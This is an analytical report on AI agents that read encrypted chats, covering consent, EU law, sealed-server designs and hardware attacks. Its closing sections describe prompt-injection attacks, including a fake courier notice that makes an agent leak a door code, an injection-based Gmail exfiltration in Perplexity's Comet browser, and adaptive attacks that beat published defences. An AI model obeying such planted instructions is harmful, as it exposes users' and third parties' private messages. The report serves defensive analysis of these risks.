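OpenAI's plugin gave the two sides a concrete case to argue about. In interviews with Sataua, the security and privacy expert Paul Walsh called it "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology". Walsh accepted that the mathematics of the encryption was intact, but said that if another system can read a message before encryption or after decryption, "you have broken the fundamental concept". Walsh's contacts would never learn that a third party was reading their messages. Walsh compared the plugin to spyware and said it could endanger people who rely on encrypted messages for sensitive conversations.

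Dave Richardson, the chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thought the word "spyware" was "a little too strong". Spyware takes information without the user's permission, whereas the plugin is off by default and users have to grant it access. But Richardson agreed with much of Walsh's point, saying that people who give OpenAI or Anthropic access to their messages lose many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption and take on significant risk.

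OpenAI replied that, with the plugin, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires them and by default stores the resulting conversations on the user's Mac.

If the software works as described, these limits prevent bulk collection of people's messages. Walsh's objection still stands, because OpenAI's model processes Ben's messages whenever Ana asks about their thread. Richardson is right that permission separates the plugin from spyware, but that permission comes from Ana, and Ben would find the difference hard to notice.

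The issue also extends beyond one product. Anthropic has listed its iMessage extension for Claude since March 2026. Richardson's company, which sells phone protection, analysed more than 420 million iOS and Android apps and found that AI-related apps had gained permissions and capabilities over the past year.

### Where Knodel and colleagues draw the line

Knodel and colleagues offer a more exact test than "the encryption is intact" or "the promise is broken". They separate standalone assistants, which receive only what a user sends them, from integrated assistants, which process the encrypted conversations. Their paper is mainly about assistants that messaging companies and phone makers build in.

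As of March 2025, Meta AI in WhatsApp was standalone in the search bar and in its own chat, but integrated when a user typed its name in a conversation with other people.

They then rank apps in five categories:

1. **Strict end-to-end encryption.** No third party ever sees or uses any message content, whatever the settings. No major app met this standard.
2. **End-to-end encryption as commonly practised.** The app makes small exceptions, such as link previews, and users can turn them all off. Signal and WhatsApp were here.
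3. **Encryption with an opt-out.** Full protection is available, but it is off by default or users can switch it off. Zoom is the example.
4. **Encryption for some features.** No combination of settings protects all the main content. Telegram is the example.
5. **No end-to-end encryption.**

An integrated assistant that sends readable messages to the cloud moves an app down this list. The app falls to the third category if users can turn the assistant off for the whole app, to the fourth if they can turn it off only chat by chat, and to the fifth if they can't turn it off at all.

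The test's weak point is its treatment of backups. Knodel and colleagues allow link previews and similar features because these expose strictly limited amounts of content, but they don't extend this exception to AI assistants, which may process a great deal. Yet they keep WhatsApp in the second category despite its unencrypted backups, which can contain a user's entire message history. If an app can offer an optional backup of everything and still be called end-to-end encrypted, it isn't obvious why it can't offer an optional assistant that reads one thread. One possible answer is that a backup company only has to store the messages, whereas an AI company has to use them, but that distinction has more to do with purpose than with the amount of content.

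Their four recommendations depend less on where exactly the categories begin and end:

- **Training.** Companies should not train a model that other people use on encrypted messages. A model's answers depend on its training data, and models sometimes reproduce parts of that data almost word for word. Strangers could then receive answers that draw on Ben's messages.
- **Processing.** The work should happen on the user's own device where possible. If it happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the messages without breaking encryption, and they should serve only to answer that user's requests.
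- **Disclosure.** A messaging company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation. A footnote is not enough.
- **Consent.** AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on. Companies should ask for this separately from consent to the messaging service, make it as easy to withdraw as to give, and renew it from time to time.

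Apple's AI features followed some of these recommendations in early 2025 but not others. Processing on the iPhone complied with the recommendations on training and processing. Apple's optional link to ChatGPT did not, because OpenAI could train on requests from people who had signed in to their ChatGPT accounts. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* still warns that OpenAI may log such requests and train on them. The AI features were off by default when they launched in iOS 18.1 but on by default in iOS 18.3, against the recommendation on consent.

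An agent that Ana adds herself falls between an integrated assistant and a message she pastes into a chatbot. Knodel and colleagues argue that integration is worse than pasting because it breaks the messaging company's own promise and makes disclosure a routine part of how the app works. WhatsApp breaks no promise when Ana links a connector it never approved, but once connected, the agent routinely reads her chats, much as an integrated one would. As more people use such agents, it matters less to Ben whether the messaging company built them in.

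### What WhatsApp's label covers

WhatsApp calls a message end-to-end encrypted only if it goes directly between the devices of the people in the conversation, according to WABetaInfo. Chats with outside agents go through a Meta service, so they don't meet this definition, and WhatsApp labels them accordingly. This labeling is clearer than the earlier notice for Meta AI, in which WhatsApp told users that "personal messages" stay private and never go to Meta. Knodel and colleagues objected that people could easily think their questions to Meta AI were personal messages. They wanted WhatsApp to tell users directly that Meta receives what they write in that chat.

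For chats between people, however, the encryption notice can mislead in a way WhatsApp may be unable to fix. The notice covers how a message travels but not who reads it at the other end, so Ben sees the same notice whether Ana reads his message on her laptop or a hosted gateway passes it to two companies.

### The people who never agreed

Ana can consent to an agent for herself, but not for Ben. Knodel and colleagues point out that the law generally lets one person consent for another only in a recognised role, such as legal representative. Ben's message is also about Leo, a child who isn't in the conversation.

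The problem grows quickly in groups because every member receives every message, so everyone's privacy depends on the least careful member. Suppose that 5% of people use an agent that reads their chats, and that each decides independently. When Ben chats with one other person, there is a 5% chance that person uses such an agent. In a class group with 30 other parents, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that a fairly rare habit can affect most large groups.

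This also weakens a social benefit of encryption. When billions of people use encrypted apps, a journalist's source or a dissident doesn't stand out by using one. Knodel and colleagues value defaults partly for this reason. If AI features are off by default, people who do nothing keep their protection, at least against their own apps.

Proton, which sells a rival assistant, suggests that users of OpenAI's plugin consider asking their contacts for permission. This is polite and practical when Ana is messaging only Ben, but it is hardly workable for a family group of twenty, and it can't cover years of old messages from people she has lost touch with. Even if every member of a group agreed, that might not be enough. Some of the scholars Knodel and colleagues discuss argue that privacy in shared information belongs to the group, so individual consent misses part of what is at stake.

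Others would rely less on consent and more on duties. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies holding sensitive information should owe the people it concerns the kind of loyalty a professional owes a client. Daniel Solove would add duties not to thwart people's reasonable expectations or expose them to unreasonable risks. Such duties could protect Ben even though he never dealt with Ana's agent.

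Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain what Ben could reasonably expect. It holds that the norms of the setting in which someone shares information should govern how others use it. Ben gave Ana the door code so that she could collect Leo. An agent that reminds her of the code on Thursday arguably serves that purpose, but a company that keeps the code for a year or trains a model on it does not.

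### Why an agent is more than a screenshot

If Ana sent her sister a screenshot of Ben's message, few people would say that WhatsApp had stopped being encrypted. This comparison is a good reason not to treat an agent as a flaw in the cryptography, but for several reasons it doesn't show that agents change little.

To take a screenshot, Ana has to look at a message and decide to share it. With an agent, she decides once, and the software then chooses which messages to read. A request about Thursday might retrieve Ben's message along with a dozen unrelated ones, and Ana may never learn which the agent used. Walsh also sees a moral difference, saying that someone who shares a screenshot betrays a friend's trust but does not let a third party inside the conversation.

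An agent can expose far more than screenshots do, because it can search ten years of messages in response to one question. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's plugin can also analyse the archive and summarise who a user talks to and what about. Ben may have mentioned a medical appointment in March, a new address in June and a holiday in August. Each detail was harmless to tell Ana, but a search can combine them into a record of his health, where he lives and when his home is empty.

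A summary, unlike a screenshot, may misstate what Ben wrote. Encrypted messaging normally also protects a message's integrity, meaning that any change made in transit can be detected. Knodel and colleagues ask whether a false AI summary should count as a breach of that guarantee, particularly if one member of a group tricks the AI into misrepresenting another. Ana can still check the original, which is partly why they leave the question open, but she can't take back a message that has already gone to a third party.

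Screenshots are worse in some ways. Ana could post one publicly, or her phone might automatically copy it to a photo service where it stays for years. According to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately*, WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, argued for building AI into the app so that people don't have to screenshot a conversation and upload it to an ordinary chatbot to get a summary. Cathcart was promoting Meta's own product, but a ban on agents would not keep messages away from AI companies. It would mostly limit those companies to the messages that people take the trouble to copy.

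### Copies that courts and thieves can reach

When a grand jury demanded user data from Signal, the company had almost nothing to hand over. If Ana's agent keeps Ben's message in the cloud, an investigator could ask the agent's maker for it instead. Walsh calls this a "side door" around encryption. A hacker or a dishonest employee could use it too.

This way around the encryption exists only if a copy of the conversation is stored outside the user's computer. OpenAI's default of storing the plugin's conversations on the user's Mac therefore gives real protection, though someone who steals an unlocked or poorly secured computer could still find them. If Ana chooses cloud storage and later deletes the conversation, Proton says that removal takes up to 30 days and that OpenAI may keep data longer for legal or security reasons.

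Courts can extend that time. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new conversations until that September. The people whose words were in those chats had nothing to do with the case, and someone like Ben would have had no reason to follow it.

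Proton also warns that US agencies could obtain messages from OpenAI without a warrant, through National Security Letters or the surveillance law Section 702. The warning about the letters is overstated, because agencies can use them to demand certain account records but not the content of messages. Section 702 does cover content. It targets foreigners outside the United States, so it should worry Ana and Ben more than it would two Americans.

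Training a model on messages creates a kind of copy that nobody can reliably delete. Proton says that OpenAI trains on conversations by default for its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, but not for business and education accounts, and that the same rules apply to text from the Messages plugin. Ana can turn training off, but Ben cannot do it for her, and turning it off later doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

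Professionals have stronger reasons to avoid such copies. In *Is AI reading your attorney-client text message*, the law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to use only their firm's devices to communicate with clients, keep per-message approval switched on, and avoid text messages for highly sensitive matters. Even if a lawyer follows this advice, the client's own phone may still share everything with an agent.

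### What EU data protection law says about other people's messages

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, no matter who typed it. Ben's message is therefore his personal data, and partly Leo's.

Ana probably has no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. She would lose that exemption if she used the agent to handle customers' messages for a business. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such personal activities, so the GDPR still applies to the maker of her agent.

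That company needs a legal basis for using Ben's message. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and nobody has asked Ben, so the company would more likely rely on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. For that, the use must be necessary for a genuine interest, and Ben's rights must not outweigh that interest.

The result probably depends on what the company does with the message. Reading it once to tell Ana when to be at the school is fairly easy to defend. Keeping it indefinitely is harder to defend, and training a model on it is harder still. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, stressed transparency and people's reasonable expectations. Ben would hardly expect an AI company he has never heard of to train a model on his door code. If he had written about his health, religion or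 sex life, the company would need stronger legal grounds.

The GDPR also requires companies to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else. Taken literally, this means the agent's maker would have to write to Ben and everyone else who has ever messaged Ana. The law allows an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and contacting all these people would be intrusive. But if the company relies on the exception, Ben will have little chance to use his rights to see or erase his data, because he won't know where to send a request.

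An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, prohibits intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned", which seems to include Ben. The directive probably covers services such as WhatsApp, because the EU widened its definition of communications services in December 2020, though Knodel and colleagues considered this coverage not completely clear. It is harder to say whether an agent "intercepts" a message that has already reached Ana's phone. The directive has a separate rule for reading data stored on a device, but that rule requires the consent of the device's user, which Ana has given. The Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2017 and withdrew it in February 2025.

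Opening a platform under the DMA does not remove these duties. Even if Google must let an outside agent read the screen, the agent's maker still needs its own legal basis for using Ben's words. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together in October 2025. The draft covers the DMA's right to move data to another company and connections between messaging services. They took comments until December 2025 and planned to adopt a final version in 2026.

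European privacy regulators considered a similar problem in 2017, in guidance on the GDPR's right to move data between companies. They said that a company receiving someone's data should not use information about other people for its own purposes, and that this information should stay under the control of the user who requested the transfer. Applied to agents, this rule would let Ana's agent search Ben's messages for her, but would not let the agent's maker train on them. That would be a sensible compromise, since it protects Ben without giving him a veto over Ana's use of an agent.

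### What a sender or an app can do

Ben's options are limited because the agent runs at Ana's end. He can set his messages to disappear so that an agent Ana installs next month won't find them, but that won't stop a connector that copies each message on arrival. He can also tell her the door code by phone. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* questions whether people can protect a conversation once the other person has enabled an assistant. If the agent has full access to Ana's device, Ben mostly can't, except by asking her to keep it out of their conversation.

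WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting, launched in April 2025, gives Ben some control over AI features inside the app. It is off by default and must be turned on separately for each chat, according to *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does*. EFF explained that a viral post was wrong to claim that Meta's AI could read people's private conversations unless they turned the setting on. But when someone calls on Meta AI in a chat, that part of the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted, and Meta may use it for training. The setting helps prevent this, but it does not protect against a connector or a program that reads the screen.

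Signal went further in November 2026, when it updated its iPhone and Android apps to limit AI agents' access to chats by default. Cluley (2026) explained in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* that the update targets features that let Siri and Gemini look at what is on the screen and act on it. Klosowski (2026) called the protection a useful new barrier in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*.

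The default matters because Ben cannot change the settings on Ana's phone. If she leaves them alone, the update protects his messages there as well as on his own phone. The default also weakens Whittaker's claim that agents threaten app makers' ability to build safely, but only slightly, because an app can hide its screen only if the operating system cooperates. Blocking agents from reading the screen also doesn't stop an agent that receives messages through notifications or a linked device.

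Such blocks have drawbacks. Cluley acknowledges that some people like having an assistant turn a message into a calendar entry. Blocks can also make apps harder to use for people with disabilities. When Signal stopped Windows from capturing its desktop app in May 2025, it used a setting intended for copyrighted video and warned that screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly.

A messaging company can also decline to offer its data to assistants. Apple's AI features can draw on content from another company's app if the developer has connected the app to them, and the connection then stays on until the user turns it off. Declining to connect is more reliable than a screen block because the assistant never gets official access to the data.

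### Whether a refusal could break a duty to open

The DMA's duties apply only to gatekeepers. Signal is not a gatekeeper, so it can refuse to share chats with any agent without breaching the DMA. Google must treat outside agents and Gemini equally, so it can respect Signal's refusal only if the refusal also applies to Gemini.

Meta would find it harder than Signal would to refuse outside agents. No DMA duty clearly requires Meta to let agents read WhatsApp chats, but general competition law still applies, as the order about assistants on the Business API showed. If Meta kept outside agents out of people's chats while letting Meta AI summarise them, rivals could argue that it was using privacy as an excuse. Meta would have a better security argument than it had in the API case, because the agents would see messages from people like Ben. To make that argument convincing, Meta would have to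 show that its own assistant handles those messages more safely, or keep its assistant out too.

Apple has the most freedom on the Mac because the EU has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not macOS. Apple could narrow the permissions that OpenAI's plugin uses there without breaching the DMA's duties on operating systems, for instance by letting users share one conversation instead of the whole disk. On the iPhone, Apple would have to apply a similar restriction to Siri or justify the difference on security grounds.

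## Can an agent process messages without its operator seeing them?

An agent can process messages without its operator seeing them if the model runs on the user's own device, or in a data centre on hardware designed to prevent the operator from reading the data. Apple uses both methods for its AI features, Meta uses the second in WhatsApp, and outside companies can already do some of the same. But models that fit on a phone are less capable, and researchers keep finding flaws in the protected data-centre systems. Neither method stops an agent from forwarding messages to someone else.

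### Models that run on the phone

Apple introduced two models for its devices in 2026. According to Apple, the smaller has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the larger has 20 billion. The larger runs only on Apple's most capable devices, and it is too big even for their working memory. The software therefore keeps it in slower storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request.

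These models can take dictation, correct a draft or read a message aloud. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the small model's answers to its 2025 predecessor's on 45.6% of prompts, and the predecessor's on 23.3%. Other developers can use an Apple model on the device and supply tools for it to call. An outside company could therefore build a simple agent that finds Ben's message on Ana's Mac and reminds her about the school run without sending the text to any server.

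An agent that runs on the user's device can't read much at once. Apple (2026) offers developers an on-device context window of 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices with this year's software. That is roughly 3,000 or 6,000 English words, and it has to hold the instructions and the answer as well as the messages. Two hundred unread posts of 20 words each would come to 4,000 words, too many for the smaller window. Software can search first and load only matching messages, but a question like "What have I promised to do this week?" has no obvious search term. Apple's server model offers developers 32,768 tokens, and Apple sends complex reasoning and the most demanding tool use to a still larger model in a data centre.

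Users may not know whether they are using a local model or one on a server. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested Apple's features on an earlier version of macOS. Proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, but summaries of selected text and suggested email replies needed Apple's servers. The system made this choice in the background and had no setting for using only local models.

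An outside developer can switch an app from Apple's on-device model to its server model by changing one line of code. The same programming interface can call Claude and Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). An agent that keeps a user's messages on the device could therefore start sending them to a cloud company after a routine update.

An agent that runs on a local model can also send data off the phone through its tools. If Ana asks the agent to book a taxi for the school run, it has to give the taxi company the address and the time. If it searches the web, the search engine receives the query. Anyone who wants an agent to keep messages on the phone has to check where each tool sends its data, as well as where the model runs.

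### Sealed processors

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The model inside still works on readable text, but the hardware stops other software on the machine from reading that text and encrypts data sent from the processor to main memory. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, chose this approach for private conversations with a cloud model because other privacy techniques made the answers worse or ran several orders of magnitude slower.

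Sealing a server is of little use if Ana's phone can't tell it from an ordinary one, so the server has to prove what software it is running. This is called attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. It signs the fingerprint with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. Ana's phone can check the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compare the fingerprint with a published list.

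### WhatsApp's Private Processing, step by step

WhatsApp uses a system of this kind, called Private Processing, to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. The system also runs Incognito Chat, as PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* explains. Meta announced this feature in May 2026 for conversations with Meta AI that the company itself cannot read. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the process. If Ana asks for a summary of her family group, it goes as follows:

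1. **Anonymous credential.** Ana's phone obtains a token showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app, but not whose app it is.
2. **Hidden address.** The phone sends its request through a relay that an outside company, Fastly, runs. Fastly sees the phone's IP address but can't read the request. Meta receives the request without the address and picks a sealed server without knowing that it is for Ana.
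3. **Attestation.** The server returns a signed fingerprint of its software, along with a random number that Ana's phone has just chosen. The number stops an impostor from reusing an old proof.
4. **Public log.** The phone checks that the company Cloudflare has recorded this software version in its log. If the entry is missing or out of date, or Meta has withdrawn the version, the phone sends no messages.
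5. **Encryption.** The phone and the server agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the unread messages with it. Meta's other machines pass along only ciphertext.
6. **Summary and deletion.** The model writes the summary, and the server encrypts it for Ana's phone. The server keeps nothing after the session, so in a longer conversation with the AI the phone has to send the earlier messages again each time.

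Hiding Ana's identity makes it harder to target her. An attacker who had broken into one server couldn't route her messages to it, and would have to compromise the whole system to be sure of getting them. The protection varies by feature, because some phones connect directly to the server once Meta's system has picked it. Meta may then see the phone's IP address.

The log discourages secret changes. Ana's phone would reject a server running an unlogged version, so Meta would have to log any version that copied messages, and researchers might then find it. But an entry in the log doesn't show that a program is safe. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the programs, but it keeps the models and their built-in instructions private and logs only their fingerprints. Cloudflare also keeps the log as a simple list, without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders check for themselves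 that nobody has rewritten its history.

Ana also has to trust WhatsApp's app, because it runs the checks on her phone. She can turn on a report of what the app sent and which proof it received, but the same app produces the report.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched its system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It also uses anonymous tokens, an outside relay, attestation and servers that delete requests after answering them. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding work, including the use of tools by agents, would run on Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. A request for Siri to act on Ben's message could therefore go to a data centre owned by Google, which makes Gemini.

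Apple keeps control of the software there, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. It also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. It requires proof from at least two independent suppliers for components that could leak user data if someone compromised them. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

Apple says it will publish all the programs for public inspection, whereas Meta limits access to eligible researchers. WhatsApp gives users more control over when their text goes to the cloud, because Private Processing runs only after they take some action.

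### What independent examiners found

Meta commissioned two audits before launching Private Processing. NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, and Trail of Bits' took 12 weeks of work. heise online's *Writing Help* reported that the audits listed 49 issues, 28 of them from Trail of Bits.

Eight of Trail of Bits' findings were high severity, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them. In one case, the server loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to add a program that copied every message, and the server would still have passed the phone's check. In another, the proof contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into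 a sealed server once could have reused its proof on an ordinary machine indefinitely, and users' phones would have sent their messages there.

Trail of Bits' audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), also found that Meta could have used the way it changed certain encryption keys to identify users who were meant to be anonymous.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, publishing its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the mistakes were in how Meta built the system, not in the basic idea, but warned that other companies were likely to repeat them. Meta paid for Trail of Bits' work, but the published findings are detailed and unflattering enough to be credible. Meta has revised its white paper twice since the audits, so the audits may not cover everything the system now does.

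In a study Apple did not commission, Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it uses the published protocol. They also found no sign that the model's answers depended on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's promise. But they found problems with the tokens, though none exposed anyone's messages. Tokens that should work only once worked two to five times, and the servers did not check that a token belonged to the device using it, although Apple's documentation says they do. A value stored with each token could also reveal which requests came from the same device, but only to the server handling them.

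Researchers can't rebuild Apple's finished programs from source code, so they can't easily confirm that the code Apple publishes matches what it runs. Meta has made progress on this problem, but Trail of Bits still considered it a challenge. Dittmar and colleagues finished their experiments in March 2026, before Apple expanded into Google's data centres. Apple (2026) has published an Ernst & Young report on the controls for setting up its private cloud, covering the year to April 2026. Such reports assess a company's procedures and don't replace a search for flaws in the code.

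### Physical attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat sealed processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5, and therefore against the latest protections from Intel and AMD, according to SecurityWeek.

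TEE.fail exploits the way these chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who records the memory traffic can use patterns in it to work out secret keys. CyberInsider reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier (2025) pointed out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to take control of the core of the server's operating system. After that, the attack takes only about three minutes.

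The stolen keys can include the ones that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected server look sealed, and a phone that checked only the signature would send that server readable messages. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported that the researchers extracted some of these keys from fully updated machines. They also used the keys to undermine NVIDIA's protection for the chips that run AI models.

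Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both treat attacks by someone with physical access as outside what these products are meant to prevent. That limit is reasonable if the worry is a distant hacker, but much less reassuring if it is the company that runs the servers, because its staff have physical access to them. Sealed hardware therefore protects Ben well against snooping through software, but less well against an operator that is determined to cheat or is forced to by a government.

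Meta and Apple have added protections that should make these attacks harder to use. Meta publishes the identities of the processors in its system, so a key stolen from another AMD machine should not be enough. The relay hides who sent each request, so an attacker inside the data centre still couldn't single out Ana's messages. Apple's 2026 design for Google's data centres doesn't rely on the sealed hardware alone. But Meta acknowledges that the main memory of its NVIDIA chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips when a model needs several. It relies partly on the chips' packaging and the speed of the connections to make interception impractical.

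Other attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's technology, and a flaw Google found in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, so phones also need to check that a server has installed them. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system originally accepted the version the server reported, without checking it against AMD's signed certificate. Meta corrected this too.

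### Could an outside agent use a sealed server?

Apple now lets other companies' apps use a model on Private Cloud Compute. Developers pay nothing, and each user gets a daily allowance. A small company could therefore offer a capable agent without running its own servers. Private Cloud Compute protects Ben's message from Apple, but not from the agent's maker. The maker's app has the message before it sends the request, and nothing in Private Cloud Compute prevents the app from uploading a copy elsewhere.

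The offer is also of little use to the largest AI companies, because it covers only apps with fewer than two million downloads and the companies would have to use Apple's model instead of their own.

An outside company can build a sealed service itself, because the big cloud providers rent out the necessary hardware. Cohere, which makes its own models, offers one in which the customer's software checks the server's proof before sending any data. Sealed hardware is also meant to protect the models of companies that rent servers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) notes that without it, the hosting company's staff might inspect or copy a valuable model. However, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted a model's parameters despite this protection.

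The best-known independent project is Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* says that the user's device creates and keeps the encryption key, and that people with the right skills can check the code on the server. heise online's *Confer* reported that the project had not said which AI model it used, presumably a freely available one. In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that Confer's privacy technology would also underpin Meta AI, while Confer itself would stay independent, as quoted in Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*.

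Confer shows that a small company can offer a sealed assistant, but as a chatbot it corresponds to an own-chat agent. A sealed agent that reads Ana's conversations would need the same kind of server, plus an app on her device that sends messages only to that server. Outsiders would have to check both the server and the app.

### Who would inspect the code?

Attestation shows which program a server is running, but not whether the program is harmless. A server could pass attestation while running software that forwards every message to an advertiser. Someone therefore has to examine the code, and examine it again whenever it changes. Meta, for example, updates the base software of its sealed servers about once a week. Large companies can pay auditors and attract researchers, but a small agent maker may publish its code without anyone reading it.

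The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* automatically checks the proofs of several providers every day and scores them. It can't automatically check for backdoors, or determine who controls a provider and how openly the provider makes changes.

Ana's app verifies the server without involving Ben's phone, so Ben has to trust that Ana has picked an agent that does this properly. Even a perfect proof wouldn't settle whether their conversation still counts as end-to-end encrypted, but it would greatly reduce the number of people who could read Ben's message.

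### Must a platform share its private cloud?

The DMA does not clearly give rivals a right to use a platform's sealed servers. Article 6(7) covers features of an operating system, so it seems not to cover Private Processing, which belongs to a messaging service. Private Cloud Compute is a harder case because Apple tells developers that it is integrated into the operating system. A rival could quote that in a request for the same access that Siri has. Apple could answer that a data centre is not part of a phone, and that giving a company the size of OpenAI free access would be very expensive.

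General competition law could matter more. Under the Android Auto ruling, a dominant company has less freedom to refuse access to a platform it developed for others to use. Apple has already opened its private cloud to small developers, so it might find it harder to justify excluding large ones. Meta built Private Processing for its own features, so it has a stronger case for keeping it closed.

In a dispute over WhatsApp, Meta could still cite Private Processing's sealed servers to justify keeping outside agents away from people's chats. Rivals would then ask to meet the same standard on their own servers. Letting them do so would be a more practical remedy than making Meta run its competitors' models, and each company would pay for its own computing.

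### Why a sealed agent can still leak

If Ana's acting agent ran entirely on a sealed server, the stranger's hidden instructions could still make it send Ben's door code to the stranger, even though the agent's maker would never see the code. The sealed system would have worked as designed, because attestation covers the software and not the text the model reads.

Trail of Bits also found the same weakness in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. In its tests, four kinds of prompt injection could take private data from a user's Gmail. Sealed hardware would not have stopped these attacks, because the assistant itself sent the data out.

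Meta lists prompt injection among the threats to Private Processing, but says an injection cannot expose data to outsiders because features built on the system share no data with anyone else. This defence is sound for a summary that only Ana sees, but it would not apply to an agent that could write to other people.

Meta's claim is already too strong for features that can search the web. The model writes a search query inside the sealed server, which then sends it in readable form through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. Ana can see the queries and switch web search off. But Ben's message about Leo and the door code is only 73 characters, so a hijacked model could put all of it into one query. The search engine would receive the message but the stranger wouldn't, so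 the harm would probably be smaller than if the agent replied to the stranger.

Deleting everything after each session gives some protection against planted instructions, because they don't stay on the server. However, the phone sends the earlier conversation back with each new question, so the model rereads any hostile message in it every time.

Sealing a server can also make attacks harder to notice. An ordinary cloud company can search its records for signs that someone is hijacking its users' agents, but the operator of a sealed server can't read the conversations. It can run a filter inside the sealed part. Meta's design allows for models that classify text there, but Meta has deliberately hidden their results from itself. Such a filter could block a known attack on Ana, but if a new kind of attack got past it, the company might learn of it only from users who noticed something wrong.

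## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

The most reliable defences against prompt injection limit what the agent's software will do, whatever text the model produces. They don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but they make the agent less useful. Training and filters reduce its usefulness much less and stop most familiar attacks, though a determined attacker can often find a message that gets through.

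In the attack on Ana, a stranger's fake delivery notice makes her acting agent send out Ben's door code. Each defence interrupts this attack at a different point.

### Training and filters

AI companies train models on examples of planted instructions so that they learn to ignore them and continue with the user's task. Developers can also mark outside text to show where it came from (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after that text (prompt sandwiching). A filter is a separate model, usually a small one, that checks incoming text before the main model reads it and blocks anything resembling an attack. Neither training nor filtering is certain to stop planted instructions.

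Developers have mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, two of which dealt mainly with jailbreaks, against attackers that adapted to each defence. Automated attackers repeatedly proposed messages, scored the results and used the best messages to write the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

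Original evaluations of most of the 12 defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers exceeded 90% against most of them. The success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, a training method. PIGuard did best of the four filters, but attackers still beat it 71% of the time. In a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

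Many of the winning messages didn't look like attacks. One said that a new company policy required the agent to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A stranger could similarly tell Ana's agent that a courier needs her door code to complete a delivery. Couriers do ask for door codes, so a filter strict enough to catch this message would also block genuine ones.

The attackers in the study had advantages that a criminal writing to Ana would lack, including plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, access to the filter's confidence score. But if Ana's agent is a public product, a criminal can open their own account, test messages on the agent until one works, and then send it to thousands of people.

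Models have also improved since 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had its full budget of queries. That is far better than the 2025 results, but about a third of the full-budget attacks still succeeded.

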